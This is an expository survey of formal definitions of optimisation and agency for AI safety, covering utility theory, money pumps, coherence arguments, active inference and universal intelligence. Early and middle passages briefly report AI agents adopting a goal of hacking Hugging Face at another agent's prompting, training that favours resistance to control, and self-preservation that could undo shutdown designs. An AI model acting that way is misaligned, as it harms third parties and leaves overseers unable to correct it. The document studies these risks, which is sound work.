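# Mathematical definitions of optimisation and agency

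## What a definition of optimisation or agency has to do

In the theory of AI safety, optimisation means steering the future into a small region of what was possible. This is the one-line summary in *Optimization*, a reference page by the research group Dovetail. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Both descriptions are loose, even for simple cases. A rock rolls downhill, a thermostat holds a room at a steady temperature and a chess engine wins games, but the descriptions don't give us a clear way to decide which of them pursues a goal, or why.

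The philosopher Daniel Dennett posed a version of this puzzle. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) explains that it has no quick answer because any system with an output fits some goal. One can say that the rock's goal is to roll down the hill, or to convince observers that it is a rock. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees perfectly achieves the goal of staying at 20 degrees.

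No formal definition of optimisation or agency is generally accepted. According to *Defining optimization*, a page on the open problem, people tend to feel that they know optimisation when they see it but struggle to define it. Companies also define agents differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's definition, systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, with Anthropic's, systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. The first concerns what the system gets done and the second what controls it from inside, so a product could meet one definition and not the other.

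People who worry about AI want to know what counts as an optimiser or agent because many of their arguments concern systems that steer the world strongly towards some outcome. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give two standard reasons for concern: competent pursuit of a goal can turn harmful in conditions the designers did not foresee, and agents with quite different goals may all benefit from gathering resources and preserving themselves. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training favours resistance to control, because controls rule out some of a system's highest-scoring courses of action. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that the goal came from another AI agent, not a person. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, worries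 that a programmer might unknowingly train a system that does optimisation of its own. People disagree about whether these arguments need a formal definition.

### The basic concepts

The rival definitions share a few mathematical ideas, and a toy example from Kenton and colleagues illustrates most of them. A mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the intended direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1.

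An *outcome* is a way the world, or the part of it under study, can turn out. Here the two outcomes are that the mouse gets the cheese and that it doesn't. A *probability distribution* gives each possibility a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For the location of the cheese, the numbers are 0.9 and 0.1.

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better but leaves out how much better. In chess, a win ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes, so that gambles can be compared by their average utility. If a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a certain draw has the same average utility as a coin toss between winning and losing. If they score 3, 1 and 0, as in football leagues, the coin toss averages 1.5 against the draw's 1, even though the ordering is the same. The unit and zero point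 are arbitrary, because doubling every utility or adding ten to each doesn't change which choice is best.

*Bits* measure how improbable an event is. An event with probability *p* has −log₂ *p* bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. A chance of one in eight is 3 bits, the same as three coin tosses that all land heads. Cheese on the left, at one in ten, is about 3.3 bits, and cheese on the right, at nine in ten, is about 0.15. Some formulas use natural logarithms instead, and on that scale one bit is about 0.69.

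A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that gives an action for each history of observations. The *environment* is whatever responds to those actions with new observations or states. "Always go right" is a policy, and the ice and the cheese belong to the environment. If the cheese is worth 1 and its absence 0, "always go right" earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 on average, and "always go left" earns 0.30. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best policy. Here it is 0.40 for "always go left" and 0.20 for a mouse that tosses a coin.

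To choose well, a system may need a *world model*, which is information that lets it predict how its actions will affect the environment. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address. The drone's goal is fine, but it sets the pizza down in traffic because its map is wrong.

The last tool is the *causal model*, which consists of a set of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a mechanism for each variable that fixes how it depends on its causes. An *intervention* replaces one mechanism and leaves the others alone. For example, seeing smoke is normally evidence of fire, but not if you have just made the smoke with a smoke machine. The notation do(smoke = yes) marks the second case. An intervention can also change how the parts of a system are connected. Levine imagines wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of its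 heater, so that it responds to a cooling room by cooling it further. For the mouse, an intervention might put the cheese on the left nine times in ten. "Always go right" then earns 0.30, and what had been the best policy has a regret of 0.40.

### Behaviour and structure

A definition can be based on what a system does in response to its inputs, which is its *behaviour*, or on how it works inside, which is its *structure*. The distinction is older than AI. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early paper of what became cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) studied machines and animals by their outputs and how those outputs related to inputs, and deliberately left out their inner organisation. They counted a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as intrinsically purposeful. They excluded a clock, because its orderly movement does not tend towards a final condition, and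 a roulette wheel, because it is designed to behave without purpose. They defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal. They granted that this is too vague to apply as a test, but kept the concept because they found it useful. Much later work tries to replace "may interpret" with something exact.

In mathematics, a function is just a set of pairs, each an input with its output. As *Behavior versus structure* points out, x + x and 2x are therefore the same function, though one involves an addition and the other a multiplication. Similarly, the sorting methods quicksort and bubble sort return the same list by different steps and at different speeds. Infinitely many programs compute any given computable function. A purely behavioural definition must classify all of those programs the same way, while a structural one can classify them differently.

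Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser by its structure, so whether a system counts as one depends on the algorithm it runs. The usual argument for this view is that testers only see how a system behaves on some inputs. It may act like an agent on those inputs and not on others, whereas its inner mechanism determines what it does on all of them. Filan adds that people want a definition of optimisation partly to avoid running dangerous optimisers, so ideally they could apply it to a system's source code without running it.

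These are good arguments about evidence, and somewhat weaker ones about what optimisation is. Two systems that gave the same response to every possible input, using the same time and resources, would do the same good and the same harm, whatever went on inside them. But nobody can try every input, and a limited set of trials can leave quite basic questions open. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids of 7 to 15 squares a side towards a goal square, and compared each move with the best available one. The model's accuracy fell as the grids got larger and had more walls, but the moves alone do not show whether it pursued the goal less or just navigated worse. In another test, the grid held a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in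 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards it.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small programs that read information off a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the grid with rough positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map helps in interpreting mistakes, because a wrong turn caused by a faulty map looks the same from outside as one caused by a weak goal. Behaviour can also understate a system's capacity for agency when something prevents the system from acting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that a brain's capacity for agency is no smaller when the body cannot carry out the intended action.

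### The test systems

Eight systems are useful for trying out definitions, partly because they pull behaviour and structure apart.

The *rock* is an ordinary rock that rolls down a hillside until something stops it, and where it stops depends on where it started. Kenton and colleagues consider a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, so it cuts the flow of water as effectively as a purpose-made plug. The *ball in a valley* differs from the rock only in that it comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the slopes it is released, even if someone nudges it on the way.

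The *capped water bottle* comes from Filan, who credits the idea to the researcher Abram Demski. Without the lid, the water would evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. The lid keeps it in a tiny part of the space it could otherwise occupy, but has no moving parts and senses nothing. A *thermostat* senses the temperature, and switches a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) classes the thermostat as reactive, with no model of the room except what is implicit in its design.

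The *root-finding program* computes the square root of 2. It holds a guess *x*, calculates the error (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is the right answer, and shifts *x* a little in the direction that lowers the error. If each shift is 0.05 times the slope of the error, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.2, then 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If someone overwrote the guess with 1.7 halfway through, the program would still approach the right answer. The program changes a number in a computer's memory and hardly affects the world outside.

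A *chess engine* looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score. The *table of stored chess moves* lists positions, each with the move that the engine would play there. The table does not look ahead, and it has no move for a position that isn't listed. A table of every legal position is possible in principle, though far too large to build, and its moves would match the engine's in every game.

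The *language-model agent* is the newest of the eight and the least settled. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a language model by itself as turning a prompt into a response and keeping nothing afterwards. The agent is such a model run in a loop, where it takes in observations, reasons, acts through software tools and adds to a memory that shapes its next step. Given a goal in ordinary language, it can put together a course of action that no programmer listed in advance. It is an awkward test case because the goal arrives as text, the model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, and it is unclear whether "the agent" is the model or the model together with its tools and memory.

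### Criteria for a good definition

The most obvious requirement is that a definition classify the clear cases correctly. It should not rate the rock as much of an agent as the chess engine. Trivial goals make this requirement hard to meet. Abel and colleagues cite a classical result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no action could have earned more. Hubinger and colleagues similarly observe that the bottle cap perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. A definition therefore needs a principled way to exclude such goals. People also disagree about which cases are clear. *Defining optimization* accepts that anything that settles into a stable state is an optimiser, including the ball in the valley, and treats agents as the more interesting kind. A counterintuitive classification counts against a definition, but how much it counts depends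 on what else the definition can do.

A definition should also allow for degrees. Levine compares a thermostat, a chess engine that plans many moves ahead and a human being who pursues chosen goals for decades, and asks what exactly increases from one to the next. Researchers can already measure something important related to this question without defining a goal. The *time horizon* of an AI system is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the system completes about half the time. On one set of software tasks, it rose from seconds to about sixteen hours in the few years to May 2026.

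A scale also needs reference points. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes some for *goal-directedness*, the degree to which a system's pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour. The score should be lowest for actions chosen at random and highest for uniquely optimal ones. It should be zero for any goal that the system cannot affect, and rescaling the utility function should not change it.

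Third, a definition should make optimisation or agency measurable, at least in principle. *Defining optimization* separates a definition, which settles in principle whether a system optimises, from a practical method, which may need approximations. A good method might also yield the strength of the optimisation and its target, and *Defining agents* adds the agent's location within a larger system. Any such measurement depends on prior choices. Abel and colleagues list four, which together form a *reference frame*: where the system's boundary lies, which variables decide whether it is the source of its own actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person holds may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. They conclude that agency is always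 relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work, but even a reader who doubts the conclusion can check which choices each definition requires and whether it states them.

Finally, a definition should support theorems. Physicists keep the concept of momentum because conservation laws follow from it, and those laws hold even for collisions nobody has tested. A definition of agency would be similarly valuable if it implied something about every system that met it, including systems nobody has built yet. This requirement often conflicts with measurability. There are well-known theorems about the classical rational agent, but, as Levine notes, such an agent is assumed to have unlimited computing power, which no thermostat, chess engine or language model has.

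## Agents as maximisers of expected utility

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about the classical rational agent. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. "A guaranteed draw" is a lottery, and so is "a win with probability 0.6, otherwise a loss". The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, they match a ranking by expected utility.

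*Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N. *Independence* means that if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a coin toss between L and any third lottery N to the same coin toss between M and N. *Continuity* means that small enough changes in probability don't reverse a preference. For example, an agent that prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss will prefer the draw to a gamble that almost certainly loses, and will prefer a gamble that almost certainly wins to the draw.

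If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome ω a number, such that for any lotteries L and M

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)*u*(ω).

Here L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, L(ω) is the probability of ω in L, and each sum is over all outcomes. Conversely, preferences that break any of the axioms cannot be represented by such a function.

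We can find a chess player's utility function by setting the utility of a win at 1 and of a loss at 0, then offering the player a choice between a certain draw and a gamble that wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses. The player's preference switches from the draw to the gamble at some *p* between 0 and 1. If it switches at 0.6, a draw has utility 0.6, and we can use that value to compare options the player has never faced. An even chance of a draw or a loss has expected utility 0.3, so the player should prefer it to a one-in-four chance of a win, which has expected utility 0.25.

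On this approach, an agent is a system that follows the policy with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs about each policy's outcomes. It need not calculate utilities, because the theorem derives the utility function from its preferences. "Maximises expected utility" therefore describes a pattern in the agent's choices.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is that violating them costs money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a job candidate in 1955 with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the higher rank brings more prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays $1,000 more and she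 considers that a large difference.

The dean notices this and charges her $20 to swap her full professorship for the assistant one. He charges another $20 to swap that for the associate one, and a third $20 to give her back the full professorship. She preferred what she got at every trade, but she now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

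A candidate who knew the whole series of offers in advance could avoid this by reasoning backwards. She would accept the last trade if she reached it, so accepting the middle one would only lead back to the full professorship, with money lost. She therefore stops after one trade, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original. However, Gustafsson shows that a different series of offers would still make her lose money. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship, with no further offers, if she pays $20. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange it for the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, for the assistant one, both free of charge. She knows that she would accept the assistant professorship if she reached that offer. Since she prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one, she would accept the associate one when he offered it. Refusing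 to pay would therefore make her an associate professor, which she likes less than being a full professor with $20 less. Her backward reasoning thus leads her to pay for the full professorship, which she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson constructs money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to a pump for continuity. The conclusion is that preferences are irrational if they would lead to such a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson says the argument is not meant to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects.

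### From coherent preferences to capable AI

People in AI safety have used these results to predict how AI will behave. Harris's *Summary: Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which condenses a paper by Adam Bales, breaks the argument into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict how maximisers of expected utility behave. People usually predict worrying behaviour, such as gathering resources and resisting being switched off.

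The claim that AI will avoid exploitation depends on facts that Gustafsson's argument does not cover. A system with circular preferences loses nothing from having them if it never meets anyone like the dean. Levine still gives a reason to expect such systems to become rare. An agent that pays to go round a cycle of preferences ends up poorer, so competition may favour agents that a utility function describes well, even if nobody designed them that way. Reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, also scores their actions with a numerical reward. But Levine adds that a trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its own utility function, especially in conditions unlike its training. So even if there is pressure towards having a utility function, we may not know which one will result.

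In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) challenges the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility. A *coherence theorem*, in Thornley's sense, would show that any agent whose behaviour fits no utility function is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examines the theorems people cite and finds that none shows this. For example, Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern exploitation, and the Complete Class Theorem, which is about dominated strategies, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

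Completeness is the axiom most open to doubt. Suppose you have no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. You would prefer either pot if someone added a dollar to it, so you are indifferent between them. Suppose you also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If someone added a dollar to the egg, you may well still have no preference. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with even one such gap violates completeness.

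An agent with a gap in its preferences could be money-pumped. If it has the egg, it may swap it for the album, because it doesn't prefer the egg. It may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, which leaves it a dollar worse off. But its preferences didn't require either swap, and Thornley describes a policy that avoids the loss. Under this policy, the agent never chooses anything that it likes less than an option it has already turned down, so once it has given up the egg, it keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. The policy blocks every pump of this kind, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can reason backwards. Gaps also matter for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for them assume completeness.

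Two of Gustafsson's assumptions provide a reply to this sort of policy. The first is that only options still available affect what it is rational to choose, and the second is that a series of choices is irrational only if some choice in it is. Thornley's agent lets an offer it can no longer accept affect what it does now. Philosophers can reasonably debate whether that is rational, but the answer matters less for the prediction about AI, since a system with a memory could follow the policy either way.

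Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why not subagents*, argued that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must be maximising a utility function. They treated an agent with incomplete preferences as having several utility functions and rejecting any trade that lowers at least one of them. Thornley agreed that this rule leads to dominated strategies, but replied that such an agent could follow other rules. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), then presented theorems stating that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies.

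A subtler objection is that the gaps stop affecting what the agent does. Once Thornley's agent has given up the egg for the album, it treats the egg minus a dollar as worse than the album, although it had no preference between them before. As such choices accumulate, the agent may come to act as if its preferences were complete, which is called *trammelling* in this debate. A commenter on Petersen's article argues that Petersen's agents go through all of their trammelling at the first step rather than avoiding it. Whether trammelling occurs matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. If the gaps disappear as the AI acts, it may no longer be willing to shut down.

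### The triviality problem

Even if an advanced AI satisfies all four axioms, very little follows about its behaviour, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For any policy, we can define *U*(*h*, *a*) to be 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum possible. For example, the mouse that always tries to go left gets the cheese only 30% of the time, but it maximises a utility function that counts attempts to go left.

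Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Both maximise expected utility in this sense, and nobody can exploit them, judged by their own preferences, but neither has a goal in the ordinary meaning of the word. They need not be stupid, since the twitching robot might contain an excellent predictor of the future that has no effect on its movements.

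The trick works because the theorem puts no limit on what counts as an outcome. Shah takes outcomes to be whole histories, actions included. In a world without chance, the axioms then require only that preferences between histories be transitive, and any observed behaviour fits a transitive ranking with the actual history at the top. The same move would make the job candidate's choices consistent with the axioms if she regards "full professor after three trades with the dean" as a different outcome from "full professor". Gustafsson recognises that without some restriction no series of choices would count as a violation, and proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Philosophers can use that rule, but it depends on a prior view of what it is rational to care about, which nobody can infer from an AI's behaviour.

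Shah's function fits one policy and just restates that policy. A constant utility function, such as the reward of zero for everything that Abel and colleagues mention, fits every policy, so it can't be used to predict behaviour. *Defining optimization* does not treat this kind of triviality as a serious threat to formal definitions, but says that a good definition should clear it up.

Shah's critics mostly accept the logic of his argument. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments imply a push towards such behaviour, but not that they entail it. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, likewise grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Shah fully agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot. He also expects a system that maximises an explicit utility function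 to pursue goals most of the time, since a function has to be fairly simple to be written down. They still dispute how strongly training, competition and the wishes of developers push AI systems towards caring about outcomes, which is an empirical question that the theorem does almost nothing to answer.

### Restrictions on the utility function

One remedy is to allow only utility functions over states of the world, which ignore past events and the actions themselves. Imagine a robot in a ring of three rooms that can stay put or move one room clockwise at each step, and always moves. A utility function over histories fits this behaviour if it gives a point for each clockwise move. Now suppose the utility depends only on which room the robot is in, added up over time. If the rooms differed in value, the robot would do better to stop in the best one, so only a constant function fits its behaviour.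 If we exclude constant functions too, the robot doesn't maximise any allowed utility function. The restriction also rules out the kind of utility function that fitted the job candidate's circular choices.

A utility function over present states leaves out some perfectly good goals that concern more than the present state. For example, someone who wants to have kept a promise cares about what happened, even if the world would look the same today had they broken it. Shah argues more generally that utility functions over snapshots of the world cannot capture everything of interest, and sees no reason to simply assume that an AI will have such a function.

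Another remedy appeals to the simplicity of the utility function. A contributor to the discussion *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments...* suggests that the empirical content of utility theory is that simple utility functions will tend to explain the behaviour of highly capable agents. The contributor distinguishes this from having a simple policy. The twitching robot's utility function, "one point per twitch", is very simple, but only because twitching is a very simple policy. A chess engine's utility function, "1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss", fits on one line, although a list of the moves it accounts for would be too long to write out. (A complete table of stored moves would be judged the same way as the engine, since only behaviour counts here.) The contributor admits that the usual coherence arguments don't support the suggestion, and is unsure whether a modified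 version would. A related maximum-entropy measure, by MacDermott and colleagues, scores a goal by how well it predicts behaviour.

Even with a good restriction on utility functions, a problem remains, because we have so far assumed that the system maximises competently. The mouse from earlier always tries to go left, although the cheese is usually on the right. It may want the cheese and believe that it is on the left. It may know where the cheese is and want to avoid it. Or it may want the cheese, know where it is, and reliably choose the worse option. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not determine both an agent's goals and how rationally it pursues them. Levine cites their work for the closely related point that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model, so nobody can recover both without further assumptions, even in principle.

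More data does not help, because the rival explanations agree on every choice the mouse could make. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help much either, because "maximises *U*" and "minimises −*U*" describe the same behaviour and are almost the same length. This is a problem for teaching an AI what people want by having it watch them. A person who blunders away a chess game presumably wanted to win, but we infer this from what we already know about people, and the moves fit a wish to lose at least as well. Evidence from inside a system, like the map that Arghal and colleagues recovered, can help.

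### Active inference

Utility theory requires calculations that no real system could carry out in full. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, is an attempt to describe agents that need less computation. It treats an agent as a predictor and represents its goals as predictions that it acts to make come true. This account follows Levine's.

The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states. Ideally, it would update this belief after an observation using Bayes's rule, but that requires a sum over every possible state, and there may be far too many. Instead, the agent searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the ideal belief. It does this by minimising the *variational free energy*, which it can calculate without that sum. The free energy equals the distance between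 the candidate belief and the ideal one (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence) plus the *surprise* of the observation, which is how improbable the agent had thought the observation, in bits. The surprise doesn't depend on which belief the agent now adopts, so lowering the free energy brings the belief closer to the ideal.

To choose actions, the agent also needs a goal, and this takes the form of a second probability distribution, *g*, over observations. Observations that the agent would like to receive have a high probability under *g*. An animal whose *g* is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising relative to its goal, and does something about it. The agent scores each policy π by its *expected free energy*, and lower is better:

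𝓕(π) = Σ E[−log *g*(*x*ₜ)] − Σ I(*z*ₜ; *x*ₜ).

The sums run over time steps, *x*ₜ is the observation at step *t*, and *z*ₜ is the hidden state. The left term is the surprise the agent expects under the policy, measured against its goal. The right term is the *mutual information* between the hidden state and the observation, which is how much the agent expects to learn about the state from the observation.

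The goal term is expected utility in another notation. If we define the utility of a history as the sum of log *g*(*x*ₜ) over its observations, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. Conversely, we can convert any bounded utility function on observations into a goal distribution. Suppose the mouse gets utility 1 from cheese and 0 from no cheese. Raising 2 to the power of each utility gives 2 and 1, and dividing by their total gives a goal distribution of ⅔ for cheese and ⅓ for no cheese. The surprises are then 0.58 and 1.58 bits. "Always go right", which finds the cheese with probability 0.70, has an expected surprise of 0.88 bits, and "always go left" has 1.28. The difference of 0.40 equals the regret we found for "always go left" using utilities.

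The information term has no counterpart in utility theory. Suppose that the mouse can sniff the air before it moves, that the smell reveals for certain which side the cheese is on, and that *g* favours neither smell. The mouse was already 90% sure, so the sniff removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty on average, and the formula counts that amount in its favour. For a maximiser of expected utility, the sniff is worth only 0.05, because it raises the chance of getting the cheese from 0.70 to 0.75. If the mouse's world model also includes a coin that has landed out of sight, the formula counts a full bit in favour of looking at it, even though looking does not help the mouse get the cheese.

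Levine explains that this apparent defect spares the agent a lot of planning. A maximiser of expected utility values information only for its use, and to work out that use it must plan what it would do after every possible observation. This is easy for a mouse that can sniff only once, but quickly becomes unmanageable in longer problems. Valuing information directly, one step ahead, is a substitute that takes little computation.

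The extra term makes the scale of utility matter. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the agent's preferences. Here it makes the goal distribution much sharper, with a probability of about 0.999 on cheese, and information then counts for a tenth as much relative to cheese. An active-inference agent therefore trades off getting what it wants against finding things out at a fixed rate, and anyone who translates a utility function into a goal distribution has to choose that rate.

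The best-known objection to this family of theories is the *dark room*. If an agent only minimised its surprise relative to its own predictions, it would find the most predictable place it could and stay there. The two parts of the formula provide the standard answers. One part measures surprise against the agent's goal, and a hungry animal's goal distribution gives a low probability to sitting in the dark without food. The other, the information term, favours places where the agent can learn something.

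Kapelko (2026) takes the idea more loosely in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defining an agent as a system that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and *empowerment*. Curiosity is a reward for finding where the agent's predictions fail, and empowerment is the amount of information that its actions carry about future states. Kapelko sorts goals that would be useful to almost any agent under these headings, placing gathering resources under empowerment and self-preservation under both. But the paper combines the two quantities in a loss for the agent to minimise, while describing empowerment as something the agent maximises. Kapelko concedes that the definition has a rather weak formal basis.

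Levine's version only partly avoids the triviality problem. Because *g* covers only observations, Shah's construction works only if the agent observes its own actions. A constant utility function, which makes every policy optimal in utility theory, becomes a flat *g* that favours no observation over another. The information term still ranks the policies, so an agent with a flat *g* should explore, and a system that sits still when there is something to learn does not fit the description. But to apply the definition, we also have to choose a world model for the system. If we attribute to a rock a flat *g* and a world model in which no observation reveals anything about the hidden state, the information term is zero for every policy, and the rock's behaviour is again optimal.

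## Intelligence as average success across all computable environments

We can give a system goals and see how well it achieves them, instead of inferring its goal from its behaviour. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) bases a definition of machine intelligence on this idea. It starts from psychologists' definitions, such as the capacity to learn from experience, the ability to solve new problems, and skill at achieving whatever one wants in life. These all concern an individual dealing with its surroundings. Most imply that the individual is trying to succeed at something, and the emphasis on learning implies that it doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter condense these features into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

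To make the phrase exact, they used the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns an observation and a *reward* between 0 and 1 after each action. Rewards show the agent its goal, as food does when someone trains a dog, so the agent doesn't need to understand language. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

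An agent's score in one environment is its expected total reward. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so they don't have to choose how much to discount later rewards. They also require each environment to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each of its responses. Computable environments can still involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result.

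There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have equal weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an intelligence test might include the question of what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. Since we consider it intelligent to choose the simple rule, a measure of intelligence should give higher scores to agents that do so, at least on average.

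### The formula

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical string of a trillion random bits has a complexity of about a trillion because no much shorter program prints it. The complexity *K*(μ) of an environment μ is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. This weighting is natural if we imagine writing programs by tossing coins, since a particular program of *n* bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

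If *V*(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, the *universal intelligence* of π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments. The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which can differ from how difficult it is. An intricate environment that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

Legg and Hutter compare some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's computer, does extremely well at chess, a fairly complex environment, but fails in trivial ones, so its score is very low. An agent that records which action has been best rewarded after each observation, and acts at random a tenth of the time, scores higher. It still can't learn to alternate between two buttons, because that requires remembering its previous action. An agent with a slightly longer memory scores higher still. An agent that looks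 two steps ahead can also learn to climb a playground slide, where climbing gives no reward but sliding down gives sixteen times as much as resting at the bottom. It is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher, and Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would do.

This definition largely avoids the triviality problem. Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function made to fit its behaviour, but here the goals come from the environments, and twitching earns little reward in most of them. However, the formula measures only how well a system pursues goals set by reward. A system that ignored its rewards and pursued a fixed goal of its own could be extremely capable and still get a low score.

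The definition also depends only on behaviour, so a gigantic table of stored answers scores the same as the agent whose answers it contains. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well a machine works. Others want the definition to include efficiency. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports that Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

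Some critics reject how the formula combines scores across environments. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding the scores assumes that success in different environments is comparable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decision making across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

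Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs, testing the agent in the environments the programs describe, and replacing *K* with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way is not straightforward.

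### AIXI

The policy with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−*K*). After each observation and reward, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, so hypotheses that predicted badly lose weight. To choose an action, it considers every observation and reward that might follow, the best action it could take after each, and so on. It averages the total reward over all hypotheses, using their current weights, and takes the action with the highest average.

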